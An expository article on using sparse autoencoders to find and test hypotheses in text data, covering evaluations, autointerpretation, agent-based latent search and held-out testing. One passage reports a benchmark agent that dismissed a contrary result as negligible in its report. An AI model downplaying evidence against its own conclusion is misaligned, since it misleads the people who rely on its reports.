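Each contribution belongs to one topic. It has a direction $w_n$, which is close to that topic's average direction, and a random strength $\lambda_n$. The noise $\varepsilon$ follows a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. The task is to find the most probable total strength of each topic, given the embedding. The derivation needs three assumptions: a document contains many small contributions, all contributions from one topic point the same way, and the total strengths of different topics are independent. If every mixture of topics is also equally likely beforehand, and large total strengths are exponentially less likely than small ones, the most probable strengths $a$ are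 those that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert D-Wa\rVert_2^2+\beta\lVert a\rVert_1,\qquad a\ge 0$$

The matrix $W$ has one column per topic, and $\beta$ comes from the distribution of strengths. The first term comes from the normally distributed noise, which makes large reconstruction errors improbable. The second comes from the low probability of large total strengths. Together they form the loss of the earlier kind of SAE that penalises the sum of latent values, with $W$ as the decoder and $a$ as the latents. A top-k SAE replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of topics per document.

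If this is right, a latent is a theme that texts can share, and an SAE differs from BERTopic mainly in allowing several themes per text. Girrbach and Akata left BERTopic out of their comparison because it allows only one. They compared their method with eight other topic models on five text datasets. The test gave a language model six words, five of them from the same topic, and the model had to pick out the other one. With 50 topics, it picked correctly 54% of the time for the SAE and 45% for the next best topic model. With 500 topics, the figures were 40% and 32%, where guessing would give 17%.

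The assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly. For example, complaints about rude staff and slow service often occur together, so their strengths are not independent. Even when the assumptions hold, the derivation doesn't guarantee that training will find the true topics.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs under close to ideal conditions. They generated artificial vectors, each the sum of about 20 directions drawn independently from a set of 3,200, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on them. When all directions were equally common, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they accounted for about 67% of the variation in the vectors. In a more realistic version, where some directions were far more common than others, the top-k SAE recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, almost all of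 them common directions. HypotheSAEs uses a top-k SAE, which is somewhat reassuring, but a researcher looking for an unexpected complaint may well be looking for a rare one, which even a top-k SAE could miss.

### Known and unknown concepts

SAEs have done badly in several large evaluations, and after two of these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. In response, Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs may be less effective for detecting a known concept in texts or making a model express it, but are especially powerful for finding an unknown concept that answers a researcher's question. A concept is unknown in this sense if the researcher doesn't yet know that it answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that it predicts clicks.

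One explanation for the poor results of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on known concepts is that their reconstructions are imperfect, so their latents contain less information than the original activations. Asking a language model to express a concept is usually enough to make it do so, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

There are far too many possible concepts to check one by one when searching for an unknown one, and an SAE reduces them to a manageable list of fairly precise candidates. Peng and colleagues cite a study by Lindsey and colleagues of how a language model writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions supported that explanation. A latent that responded to all animals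 would not have been precise enough to suggest that the model had planned this rhyme.

### The evidence on known concepts

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They trained ordinary probes directly on the activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, they passed the same activations through a Gemma Scope SAE, kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, and fitted a logistic regression to those.

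Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes help someone who already has the usual tools. For each task, they chose the best of five ordinary methods on validation data and measured its AUC on test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes among the options. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly.

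SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement with small training sets, with very unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples, or with up to half of the labels corrupted. The researchers had expected SAEs to do better in these harder conditions, because a probe should need only a few labels to find a latent that already corresponds to the concept. On eight tasks where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression. For one of these tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", the eight selected latents included one for mentions of living rooms but also one for materials related to scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC by 0.024.

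AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, covers 500 concepts. According to Peng and colleagues, it compared methods for detecting each concept in generated texts with and without it, mostly from the activations of Gemma 2 2B. Four methods beat the SAE, including logistic regression and asking a language model whether the concept was present. The benchmark also tested steering, which means changing a model's output in a chosen direction. For example, a model might have to mention the Golden Gate Bridge while suggesting places to visit, and a language model graded the answer for fluency, relevance and the presence of the concept. Increasing the SAE latent that best predicted the concept worked less well than prompting for the concept or fine-tuning the model on examples of it.

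### How much the distinction explains

The known/unknown distinction fits these results, but Peng and colleagues drew it after the results were published, so the fit alone is weak evidence for it. Peng and Movva led both the position paper and HypotheSAEs, so some of the evidence that sparse autoencoders can find unknown concepts comes from the people who proposed the distinction.

Lost information explains only some of the failures. With plenty of labels, a good probe on the activation should do at least as well as one on the latents, because the latents contain no information that the activation lacks. With few labels, the relevant information is harder to find, so latents that arrange it more clearly could make up for losing some of it. Kantamneni and colleagues tested that case and found no benefit from using latents. Perhaps their latents do not match the concepts in the tasks closely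 enough.

Some results don't fit Peng and colleagues' argument that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to look for spurious correlations and poor data quality. Researchers can't fully specify these problems in advance, so SAEs should have an advantage if the argument is right. SAEs looked promising at first, but simple methods without them achieved similar results. In HypoForge's comparison, prompting also beat HypotheSAEs at finding hypotheses. Peng and colleagues acknowledge a growing number of positive results for SAEs on known concepts. One paper they cite reports that SAEs are good for steering if researchers select the right latents.

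Later evidence is also mixed. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that on CLaS-Bench, a 2026 test of making a Llama model answer in a chosen language, steering with the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the same method applied to SAE latents scored 42.3. This is consistent with Peng and colleagues' view, although the two versions intervened at different layers, so the SAE may not be the only cause of the gap. Girrbach and Akata's topic comparison, which favours SAEs for finding themes, is also consistent with that view. But Lamsiyah and colleagues trace part of a dispute over classification to the choice of baseline, which is unrelated to whether the concept was known. SAE classifiers looked good against probes that used only the last token, but their advantage shrank when Kantamneni and colleagues let ordinary probes use the other tokens too.

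Two narrower differences between detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones may explain more. First, supervised methods need labeled examples, which researchers can't provide for an unknown concept, so in discovery the SAE is compared with weaker alternatives. Second, an SAE's mistakes can matter less in discovery. If a latent for unrequested charges misses a third of the relevant reviews, a detector built on it will miss the same third, but in a search the latent can still lead to the right description. A fair test of the distinction would run the same SAE and the same alternatives on one dataset, first with the concepts given and then with them hidden.

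### Candidates from random directions

Even if an SAE produces useful candidates, they may not reflect anything it learned in training. To check this, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on activations of Gemma 2 2B while keeping some of the SAEs' parameters fixed at random values. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions. In another, they fixed the encoder directions, so chance largely determined which texts activated each latent. In a "soft-frozen" version, they let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

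To score interpretability, one language model described each of 200 latents based on the texts that activated it most strongly, and a second model used the description to predict which of 100 other texts activated the latent. For one common SAE design, the predictions were 90% accurate with the fully trained SAE and 88% accurate with the soft-frozen one. Even with a random encoder, the predictions were more than 70% accurate for about 30% of latents.

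The table gives other results for the same design at the same layer. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. The probing columns show how accurately a classifier detects a concept from the best one or five latents. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
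|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues report summary scores of 0.69 for frozen SAEs against 0.72 for fully trained ones on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. These figures use the best frozen version for each measure, and no single version achieves both scores. Across layers and models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training therefore helps, but often by less than one would expect if it were the main source of the latents' meaning.

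"Soft-frozen" also allows more learning than the name suggests. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a component of length 0.6 in a learned direction, which is large in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost perpendicular. Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which reduces the learned component to about 0.31. Editing scores fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing scores from 0.66 to 0.64, so this objection weakens their conclusion only slightly.

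Random directions can produce interpretable latents because texts with similar content have similar activations. A latent pointing in almost any direction will therefore tend to respond to texts that have something in common. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by chance.

For claims about a dataset, this does little harm. If a random direction leads to the hypothesis that reviews mentioning an unrequested charge have lower ratings, and held-out reviews confirm it, the claim is as sound as any other. Claims about a model are more vulnerable, because a readable latent is weak evidence that the model uses that concept. The result also suggests a baseline for HypotheSAEs that would be easy to run. Researchers could use a partly random SAE and count how many hypotheses pass. If nearly as many pass as with a fully trained SAE, training the SAE adds little.

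### Disagreement between seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features if they start from different seeds, the numbers that determine their random starting values. Korznikov and colleagues offer a possible reason. After 5% of one SAE's training, explained variance had reached 0.80, close to its final 0.86, while most decoder directions were still near their random starting points. If SAEs generally train this way, different seeds will produce different latents because the decoder directions start out different.

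Disagreement between SAEs trained from different seeds might still be useful if the latents that recur are the ones worth examining. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tested this in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, using Boltz-1, a neural network that predicts protein structure. They matched each latent of one SAE to a counterpart in each of two SAEs trained from other seeds. They defined a latent's stability as the average cosine similarity between its direction and those of its two counterparts, and they could compute it before a language model named any latents.

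They then ran an intruder test on 141 latents. For each latent, they showed a language model five stretches of protein, four of which activated the latent, and asked it to pick out the one that did not. A latent passed if the model was right at least half the time, and 17 passed. Seventeen latents had a stability of at least 0.5, and nine of these were among those that passed. Testing only the stable latents would therefore take 1.9 evaluations per success instead of 8.3, but it would miss eight of the 17 that passed.

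The stability filter missed some of the most informative latents. One responded to a histidine, a type of amino acid, in a short sequence characteristic of enzymes called kinases. It responded in nine of the 23 occurrences of this sequence in the data, and to no other histidine in the proteins that contained the sequence. This latent had a stability below 0.5, as did every latent for sites where proteins bind zinc. Among the latents that passed the intruder test, the filter kept six of the seven that tracked an amino acid generally but only three of the ten that responded to one in particular contexts.

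A simpler filter worked better than stability and needs only one SAE. For each latent, Jedryszek and Crook calculated the share of activating positions that contained the latent's most common amino acid. This share was at least 50% for 25 latents, 14 of which passed the intruder test. Of the five latents for functional sites that passed the test, the filter kept four and stability kept one. But the language model in the intruder test also seemed to rely largely on amino acids, since it was right 34% of the time and a rule that used only amino acids was right 36% of the time. The filter may succeed partly because it shares this bias, and Jedryszek and Crook thought of it only after looking at the same 141 latents.

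If text behaves similarly, discarding unstable latents would remove specific concepts along with the noise. There is little reason to discard them when the claim is about a dataset, since the held-out test checks the description directly. Researchers could instead pool candidates from several seeds, as Movva and colleagues did with SAEs of two sizes. Claims about a model need more caution, because a latent that appears with only one seed may reflect that SAE rather than the model.

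### Matching the generator to the question

The table suggests a starting point for common situations. Its dataset sizes are rough because there is a wide gap between the roughly 8,000 Wikipedia training articles with which HypotheSAEs did well and the headline task with fewer than a thousand examples on which it did poorly.

| Situation | Start with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is already known | A probe or a direct prompt | Finds nothing new |
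| Fewer than about 1,000 texts | Prompting with labelled examples, or a pretrained SAE | Obvious hypotheses, or latents too general for the subject |
| Several thousand texts or more, question about subjects | BERTopic | At most one topic per text |
| Several thousand texts or more, question about tone or overlapping traits | An SAE trained on the dataset | Rare concepts |
| Question about what a model computes | An SAE trained on that model's activations | Readable latents that the model may not use |

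BERTopic and an SAE are both cheap to run, so cost is seldom a reason to choose one over the other. It is a reason not to run NLParam or HypoGeniC on a large dataset. Running them on a random sample of the texts would cost less but leave fewer examples of any rare concept.

Researchers with enough held-out data can combine generators with different weaknesses, for example BERTopic for subjects and an SAE for tone. However, this adds hypotheses, and testing 40 instead of 20 lowers the Bonferroni threshold from 0.0025 to 0.00125, which makes weak effects harder to confirm. It also helps to prompt a language model for hypotheses before showing it any data. If its output already includes the hypothesis that surprise attracts clicks, finding a latent for surprise in the headlines is not a new discovery, although the held-out test can still show whether the hypothesis is correct.

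## Turning a latent into a statement that can be tested

A latent needs a description before the held-out test, because nobody can label new reviews for "latent 412" without knowing what it represents. In autointerpretation, a language model writes this description from texts that activate the latent, and often also scores the description.

### Choosing the texts to show

In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a pipeline that describes latents by showing a language model short passages with the most active tokens marked. For one latent, the marked phrases included "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", which suggests the latent responds to idioms. EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million latents this way would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

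The passages on which a latent is most active tend to have more in common than is needed to activate it, so a description based on them can be too narrow. EleutherAI found that descriptions written from the top passages alone did worse than those written from passages across the whole range of activity. Movva and colleagues found that, for a Wikipedia latent that responded to European leaders in general, the top articles could produce the description "articles about Napoleon". They therefore drew their strongly active examples from the top tenth of active texts for Yelp and Congress, but from the top half for the bills. They adjust this range for each dataset because the right level of specificity depends on the researcher's question.

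The language model also needs texts for contrast. Suppose a latent is strongly active on reviews about an unrequested charge and weakly active on reviews that mention the bill in passing. If the contrasting texts are random reviews about sushi or parking, "mentions the bill" separates them perfectly from the strongly active reviews. Using the weakly active reviews instead rules out that description, because both groups mention the bill, and the model has to find what sets the strong examples apart.

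Movva and colleagues compared this strong-against-weak design with the more common one, which contrasts the texts that activate the latent most with random ones. Across 100 Yelp latents, the F1 scores did not differ significantly, but the common design gave more specific descriptions, with higher precision and lower recall. The comparison changed both lists at once, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the weak examples. Replacing the two plain lists with a single sorted list that showed the latent's values lowered F1 by 0.06. Using ten examples in total instead of twenty lowered it by 0.03, and fifty did no better than twenty. Asking the model to reason step by step did not help, and EleutherAI also found that it led to vague descriptions. Both groups tested this with 2024 models, and Movva and colleagues thought models built for reasoning might do better.

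A latent can also get a name without anyone reading examples. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on image vectors from CLIP, a model that places images and captions in the same space. Each latent's decoder direction can therefore be compared with word embeddings, and the researchers named each latent after the closest of the 20,000 most common English words. In a user study, people found a latent's top images less consistent when the nearest word was further away. The method takes little work, but it needs an embedding space that contains both the data and the names, and a single word cannot express a condition such as "only after a negation".

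### Too broad and too narrow

The description "stop" was too broad for Gao and colleagues' "don't stop" unit. EleutherAI uses a version of this example to show that a description can also be too narrow. In that version, the unit is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", so the description "'stop' after 'don't'" misses the "won't" cases.

In an invented collection of 1,000 sentences, 100 contain "don't stop", 100 contain "won't stop", 300 contain "stop" in some other context, such as "bus stop", and 500 do not contain the word. The latent is active on the 200 sentences in which "stop" is negated. Precision is the share of sentences fitting the description that activate the latent. Recall is the share of sentences activating the latent that fit the description. Accuracy is the share of all sentences that either fit the description and activate the latent or do neither.

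| Description | Sentences that fit | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 500 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Byzantine Empire" | 0 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.80 |

Accuracy alone is a poor way to judge a description. "Byzantine Empire" is unrelated to the latent but gets a higher accuracy than "stop", because most sentences don't activate the latent, and a description that matches no sentences is counted as correct on all of the inactive ones.

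### Detection scoring

Each description in the table serves as a classifier that predicts whether the latent is active. Detection scoring applies the same test to real texts, and Korznikov and colleagues used it to compare trained and partly random SAEs. A language model reads a mixture of texts and marks those that fit the description, without seeing which ones activate the latent. The correct answers come from the SAE's activations, so the test requires no human labels.

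EleutherAI's mixture contains 50 texts that activate the latent, five from each tenth of its activation range, and 20 random texts that do not. EleutherAI warns that random texts are a weak test of precision. Hardly any of them will contain "stop", so the broad description looks almost as precise as the correct one. A harder test uses counterexamples that activate latents with similar directions, since these texts are more likely to include near misses such as "bus stop". EleutherAI tried this but did not yet consider the method thorough.

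It also had a language model write new texts from the description, to test whether they would activate the latent. For a significant fraction of descriptions, the texts failed to activate it, either because the description lacked essential context or because the model wrote poor examples. In another test, called fuzzing, the scoring model had to predict whether the marked words in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. The scoring model failed badly at spotting wrongly marked words.

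Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, turns detection scoring into an ordinary statistical estimate. Carlson sets aside 10–20% of the researcher's own texts at random, has one language model write each description from the ten texts in the remainder with the strongest activation, and has another apply it to the texts set aside. Let $Z_i$ be 1 if the latent is active on held-out text $i$ and 0 if not, and let $\hat{Z}_i$ be 1 if the language model judges that the text fits the description. With $m$ held-out texts, the estimated accuracy is the share on which the two agree:

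$$\hat{\theta}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\{Z_i=\hat{Z}_i\}$$

An approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat{\theta}\pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{\theta}(1-\hat{\theta})/m}$$

If a description is right on 82 of 100 held-out texts, the confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 0.74 to 0.90. Carlson counts a description as good if its estimated accuracy is above 0.75, so this one passes, though its true accuracy could be just below 0.75. Because the texts come from the researcher's own dataset, the score applies to that dataset. Ready-made descriptions of public SAE latents are based on other texts, often a large sample of the internet, and may fit the new data poorly.

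Carlson considers the score conservative because mistakes by the language model that applies the description count against the description, so a perfect reader would give it a score at least as high. Using accuracy is less cautious, because if a latent is active in 5% of texts, a description that fits none of the texts has an accuracy of 0.95, well above the threshold. Carlson also defines precision and recall with confidence intervals, and these are the better measures for rare latents, but the applications in the paper use accuracy.

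### Picking the best of several descriptions

A language model describes the same latent differently on different runs, so it makes sense to generate several descriptions and keep the one with the highest score. Movva and colleagues found that keeping the best of three raised F1 by 0.04 over a single attempt, and that keeping the best of five added only another 0.01.

They also checked whether selecting descriptions by F1 yields better hypotheses. For each of the 20 Yelp latents that best predicted ratings, they generated ten descriptions and kept the one with the highest F1 and the one with the lowest. The median F1 was 0.79 for the best descriptions and 0.53 for the worst. They then annotated 10,000 held-out reviews with both sets. The 20 best descriptions together accounted for 76% of the variation in ratings, and the 20 worst for 61%. For 17 of the 20 latents, the description with the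 higher F1 predicted ratings better.

The winning description's own score is too high on average, however, because picking the highest score favours descriptions that were lucky. Suppose three descriptions each have a true accuracy of 0.75 and each is scored on a separate set of 100 texts. Chance typically moves a score up or down by about 0.04, so the highest of the three will average about 0.79. With ten descriptions it will average about 0.82. The confidence interval given above will also be centred too high, because it assumes that the researcher fixed the description before looking at the scores. Carlson recommends a statistical correction for inference on winners. A simpler remedy, if there are enough texts, is to choose the description on one set and score it again on another. HypotheSAEs needs neither, because it uses F1 only to choose the description and tests the resulting hypothesis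 on separate data.

### From a predictive latent to a predictive description

The bound that Movva and colleagues prove shows how faithful a description has to be to keep a latent's predictive value. Let $Z$ be 1 when the latent is active and $\hat{Z}$ be 1 when the text fits the description, as before, and let the target $Y$ lie between 0 and 1. Star ratings would first need rescaling to that range. The separation score, here without its sign, is

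$$S(\hat{Z})=\big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\hat{Z}=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\hat{Z}=0]\,\big|$$

$S(Z)$ is the same quantity for the latent. The fidelity gap is

$$\delta=\frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\ \Pr[Z=0])}$$

and the bound is

$$S(\hat{Z})\ \ge\ S(Z)-\delta$$

Suppose the latent is active in 5% of texts, the description also fits 5%, and the latent's separation score is 0.20. If precision and recall are both 0.90, the two scores can differ by at most 0.10/0.95 = 0.105. The description's score must therefore be at least 0.095, about half of the latent's.

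An example shows how the other half of the score could be lost. Suppose 500 of 10,000 headlines activate the latent. Of these, 60% win their comparison, against 40% of the other 9,500, so the score is 0.20. The description also fits 500 headlines, 450 of which activate the latent. In the worst case, the 50 headlines that activate the latent but don't fit the description all win, and the 50 that fit the description but don't activate the latent all lose. Then 250 of the 500 headlines that fit the description win (50%), compared with 3,850 of the other 9,500 (40.5%). The difference is 0.095, which is the guaranteed minimum.

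With precision and recall of 0.70, the gap is 0.30/0.95 = 0.316. Subtracting this from 0.20 gives a negative number, so the description is not guaranteed to go with winning. In the worst case, only 30% of the headlines that fit the description win, against 41.6% of the rest, so the description goes with losing even though the latent goes with winning. The description's score usually falls by less than this. If the mismatched headlines win about as often as others with the same latent value, the description keeps a score of about 0.14. But a researcher cannot determine from precision and recall which of these cases applies.

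The guarantee is useful for few real descriptions. In this example, precision and recall must both exceed 0.81 for a latent with a score of 0.20, and 0.905 for one with a score of 0.10. Most of the significant headline hypotheses had scores between 0.09 and 0.16 in absolute value.

The bound also requires precision and recall for the whole collection, whereas Movva and colleagues measured F1 on 100 strongly active and 100 weakly active texts. Precision depends heavily on the proportion of active texts. Suppose a description fits 90 of 100 texts that activate a latent and 10 of 100 that do not, so its precision in that sample is 0.90. If the same rates hold in a collection of 10,000 texts where only 500 activate the latent, the description fits 450 of those and 950 of the others, and its precision falls to 0.32. False positives may be less common among ordinary texts than among weakly active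 ones, but checking this requires a random sample. The bound therefore explains why HypotheSAEs can work, but the description itself still has to be tested.

### Three separate claims

A researcher who has a latent, a description and a target can make three claims: the latent predicts the target, the description fits the latent, and the description predicts the target. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the others.

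One of the Yelp latents predicted ratings well enough for the Lasso to select it. Its best description, "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds", had an F1 of 0.79 and accounted for 10% of the variation in held-out ratings. Its worst description, about the management trying to respond to a problem or complaint, accounted for 0.3%, which was not significant. The latent predicts ratings equally well whichever description it is given, so testing the latent alone would not have exposed the bad description. The same was true of the mislabeled latent for slow service in the invented reviews.

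Across all 20 Yelp latents, the $R^2$ fell by 0.06 when annotations replaced the latents' values. Movva and colleagues list three possible reasons: the descriptions may be imperfect, the annotating model may make mistakes, and a yes-or-no annotation contains less information than a latent's exact value. On Congress, the same replacement did not lower the $R^2$.

HypotheSAEs tests directly whether the descriptions predict the target. Carlson's framework first selects latents with a procedure for testing thousands of hypotheses at once. Carlson tests the latents and scores their descriptions, but only infers that the descriptions predict the target. For example, Carlson reanalysed an experiment in which people explained why another participant had joined a campaign against defunding the police. Half of them had seen a tweet indicating that this participant joined after reading an article. The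 share of answers that activated one latent was 14.8 percentage points higher in that group than in the other half. The language model described this latent as "references to the Washington Post as a cited source".

The experiment supports an effect on the latent. Whether people also referred to the newspaper more often depends on where the description and the latent disagree. If the description matches the latent on 75% of answers in each group, the share of answers that fit the description could differ from the share that activate the latent by up to 25 points in either group, which is enough to cancel a 14.8-point effect. Errors this large in opposite directions are unlikely, but the researcher can easily rule them out by labeling whether each answer fits the description and comparing the two groups again.

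A claim about a dataset that passes this direct test can hold even if the description fits the latent poorly. For claims about a model, the fit matters because an intervention changes the latent. If the description is wrong, the researcher will attribute the result to the wrong concept.

### Agents that look for counterexamples

The methods above generate a description once and score it on existing texts. A researcher would also look for counterexamples by writing new sentences, such as "please stop here" to check whether the latent activates without a negation. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) automate this in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. Their agent FeatureFinder looks for latents that distinguish labelled groups of prompts, such as Spanish ones from the rest, and a second agent, FeatureExplainer, revises the descriptions.

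The FeatureExplainer agent takes a description of a latent, writes 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 closely matched texts that should not, and runs them through the model under study. It scores the description on seven measures, including detection F1, looks at where the description did badly, and proposes new ones. For one latent, the initial description was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. After revision, all the leading descriptions mentioned informal French, which the original had missed. For another latent, descriptions about code and equations scored about as well as descriptions about medical research. In that case, the agent reports that the latent responds to several things instead of giving it a single label.

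Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared each initial description with those from up to four rounds of revision. A revised description ranked first for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the agent used the same seven measures to guide its revisions. There were also up to four revisions for each initial description. If all five descriptions were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time. With GPT-4o mini, the initial description ranked first more often than the best description from any single round. Revisions of the same description probably resemble each other, which would bring the figure expected by chance below 80%, so the results may still reflect some improvement. A fairer comparison would also give the one-shot method five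 attempts, then score each method's best description on texts that neither method had used.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) reverses the task of describing a latent. An agent receives a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and has to find the latent that best represents it among the 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. The agent can write as many texts as it likes and see which latents they activate. It never sees the latent that experts chose or the evaluation texts, which include hard negatives such as English sentences about the Portuguese language. The benchmark scores the agent's choice only after it is submitted.

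Tan and colleagues ran ten agents on 20 concepts, three times each. One of their scores measures how well a latent separates texts with the concept from texts without it, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation. The best agent, Kimi K3, averaged 92.9, close to the experts' 98.9. Some agents used counterexamples well. While looking for a latent for cats, Claude Opus 5 found one with a value of 33 on sentences about real cats. It then tested the latent on "Copycat killer", where the value was 44, and "Catalytic converter", where it was 25. It concluded that the latent responded to the letters "cat" and rejected it.

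Designing a good counterexample doesn't help an agent that misreads the result. In one search for a Portuguese latent, the same model wrote a Portuguese sentence and its English translation, then chose a latent that was more active on the English (4.5) than on the Portuguese (3.8). GLM-5.2, looking for a latent for descriptions of clinical symptoms, submitted one with a value of 70 on a medical history with no symptoms, and dismissed this as negligible in its report.

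The withheld texts also exposed errors that the agents' own tests had missed. Three agents submitted latents for Portuguese that were inactive on an ordinary Portuguese sentence about rain and active on an English warranty statement. More searching did not reliably prevent such errors. Kimi K3 wrote an average of 39 texts per search and had the highest overall score, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 115 and came seventh.

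## Keeping the test independent of the search

Tan and colleagues could catch those errors because the agents had never seen the evaluation texts. A hypothesis about a target variable also needs to be tested on data that the search didn't use. When a researcher searches thousands of latents for ones that correlate with low ratings, some will rank highly by chance, and checking them on the same reviews will reproduce the same chance correlations.

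### How a search inflates results

Carlson works through an example in which an SAE measures about 10,000 concepts in participants' answers and the treatment affects 100 of them. Even if a test at the usual 5% level detects all 100, it also flags 5% of the 9,900 unaffected concepts, or 495. As a result, 83% of the 595 flagged concepts are false discoveries. The 5% level limits how many unaffected concepts are flagged, but it doesn't limit the share of false discoveries among the flagged concepts.

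A search also exaggerates the size of effects. Suppose none of the consumer group's 2,000 latents has anything to do with ratings, each is active on 350 of the 7,000 reviews, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3 stars. By chance, reviews that activate a latent will typically differ from the rest by about 0.07 stars. The most extreme of the 2,000 differences will be about 3.6 times as large, or a quarter of a star. That difference would look like strong evidence if it were the only one tested (p ≈ 0.0003), but the expected difference for the same latent on new reviews is zero.

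In 2009, Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned neuroscientists about the same mistake, which they called circular analysis. A researcher uses brain scans to pick the regions that respond most strongly to a stimulus, then uses the same scans to report how strongly those regions respond. Because noise affects which regions are picked, the reported response is too strong on average.

Clusters have a version of this problem that new data does not solve. If an algorithm divides 100 values from a single normal distribution into two clusters, it will cut near the middle. The cluster means will then differ by about 1.6 standard deviations, and an ordinary t-test will give a t of about 13, where 2 would normally count as significant, even though the distribution contains no groups. Splitting the sample does not help, because someone still has to assign the new values to clusters, and cutting them at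 the same point produces the same gap. The statisticians Lucy Gao, Jacob Bien and Daniela Witten analysed this case and proposed a test that takes the clustering into account. Comparing star ratings between clusters of reviews avoids the problem if the ratings were not used to form the clusters.

### Fixing the codebook before estimating

In *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) use "codebook" for any rule that turns texts into a few measured values, and write it as a function $g$. A codebook can be a list of keywords, a topic model or a set of instructions for human coders. The 20 descriptions from HypotheSAEs and the instructions for the annotating model together form a codebook too.

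Researchers rarely know in advance which codebook they need. They read some of the texts or train a model on them, see which categories emerge, and revise. Egami and colleagues consider this a normal and valuable part of social science, and they insist that no single codebook is correct for every question. But using the same texts to estimate an effect causes problems, including overfitting. An analyst who tries many codebooks can end up with one that fits the noise, even without intending to cheat, much as an experimenter can recode variables until a result becomes significant.

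The other result is less obvious. Causal inference usually assumes that a participant's outcome depends only on that participant's own treatment:

$$Y_i(T_1,\dots,T_N)=Y_i(T_i)$$

Here $T_i$ is the treatment of participant $i$ and $Y_i$ is the outcome. A codebook learned from the participants' answers can break this assumption even if the participants never meet. In a hypothetical experiment, 200 people read either a story about crime or a neutral story, then write their views on immigration. A topic model trained on the answers produces a topic for crime. If ten of the people who read the crime story had read the neutral one instead, fewer answers would mention crime, and the model might have merged crime into a broader topic of social problems. Participant 3's answer would then get a different score, even though participant 3 had read the same story and written the same answer.

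Egami and colleagues call this an analyst-induced violation of the assumption. When it occurs, analysts need further assumptions to work out whether an estimate is biased or how much it would vary between samples. Egami and colleagues propose learning $g$ on one part of the data, fixing it, and estimating the effect using the other part. Because $g$ is fixed, one person's treatment in the second part can no longer change another person's score. The estimate then indicates the effect to expect in a new experiment with the same codebook.

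For a workflow like HypotheSAEs, which has a third part for validation, the rule works out as follows.

| Part of the data | What researchers may do with it | What they must avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Train the SAE, select latents using the target, read texts, write descriptions | Presenting its p-values or effect sizes as evidence |
| Validation | Compare SAE sizes, wordings and annotation prompts | Presenting the winner's score as its expected performance |
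| Held-out | Annotate with the finished descriptions and run the planned analysis once | Rewording, dropping or adding a hypothesis after seeing the result |

Under the first row, researchers may look at the target as often as they like, train ten SAEs and discard nine, or follow a hunch, because nothing they do during the search can affect chance patterns in the held-out data. This suits work that depends on human judgement, which no formula can correct for afterwards.

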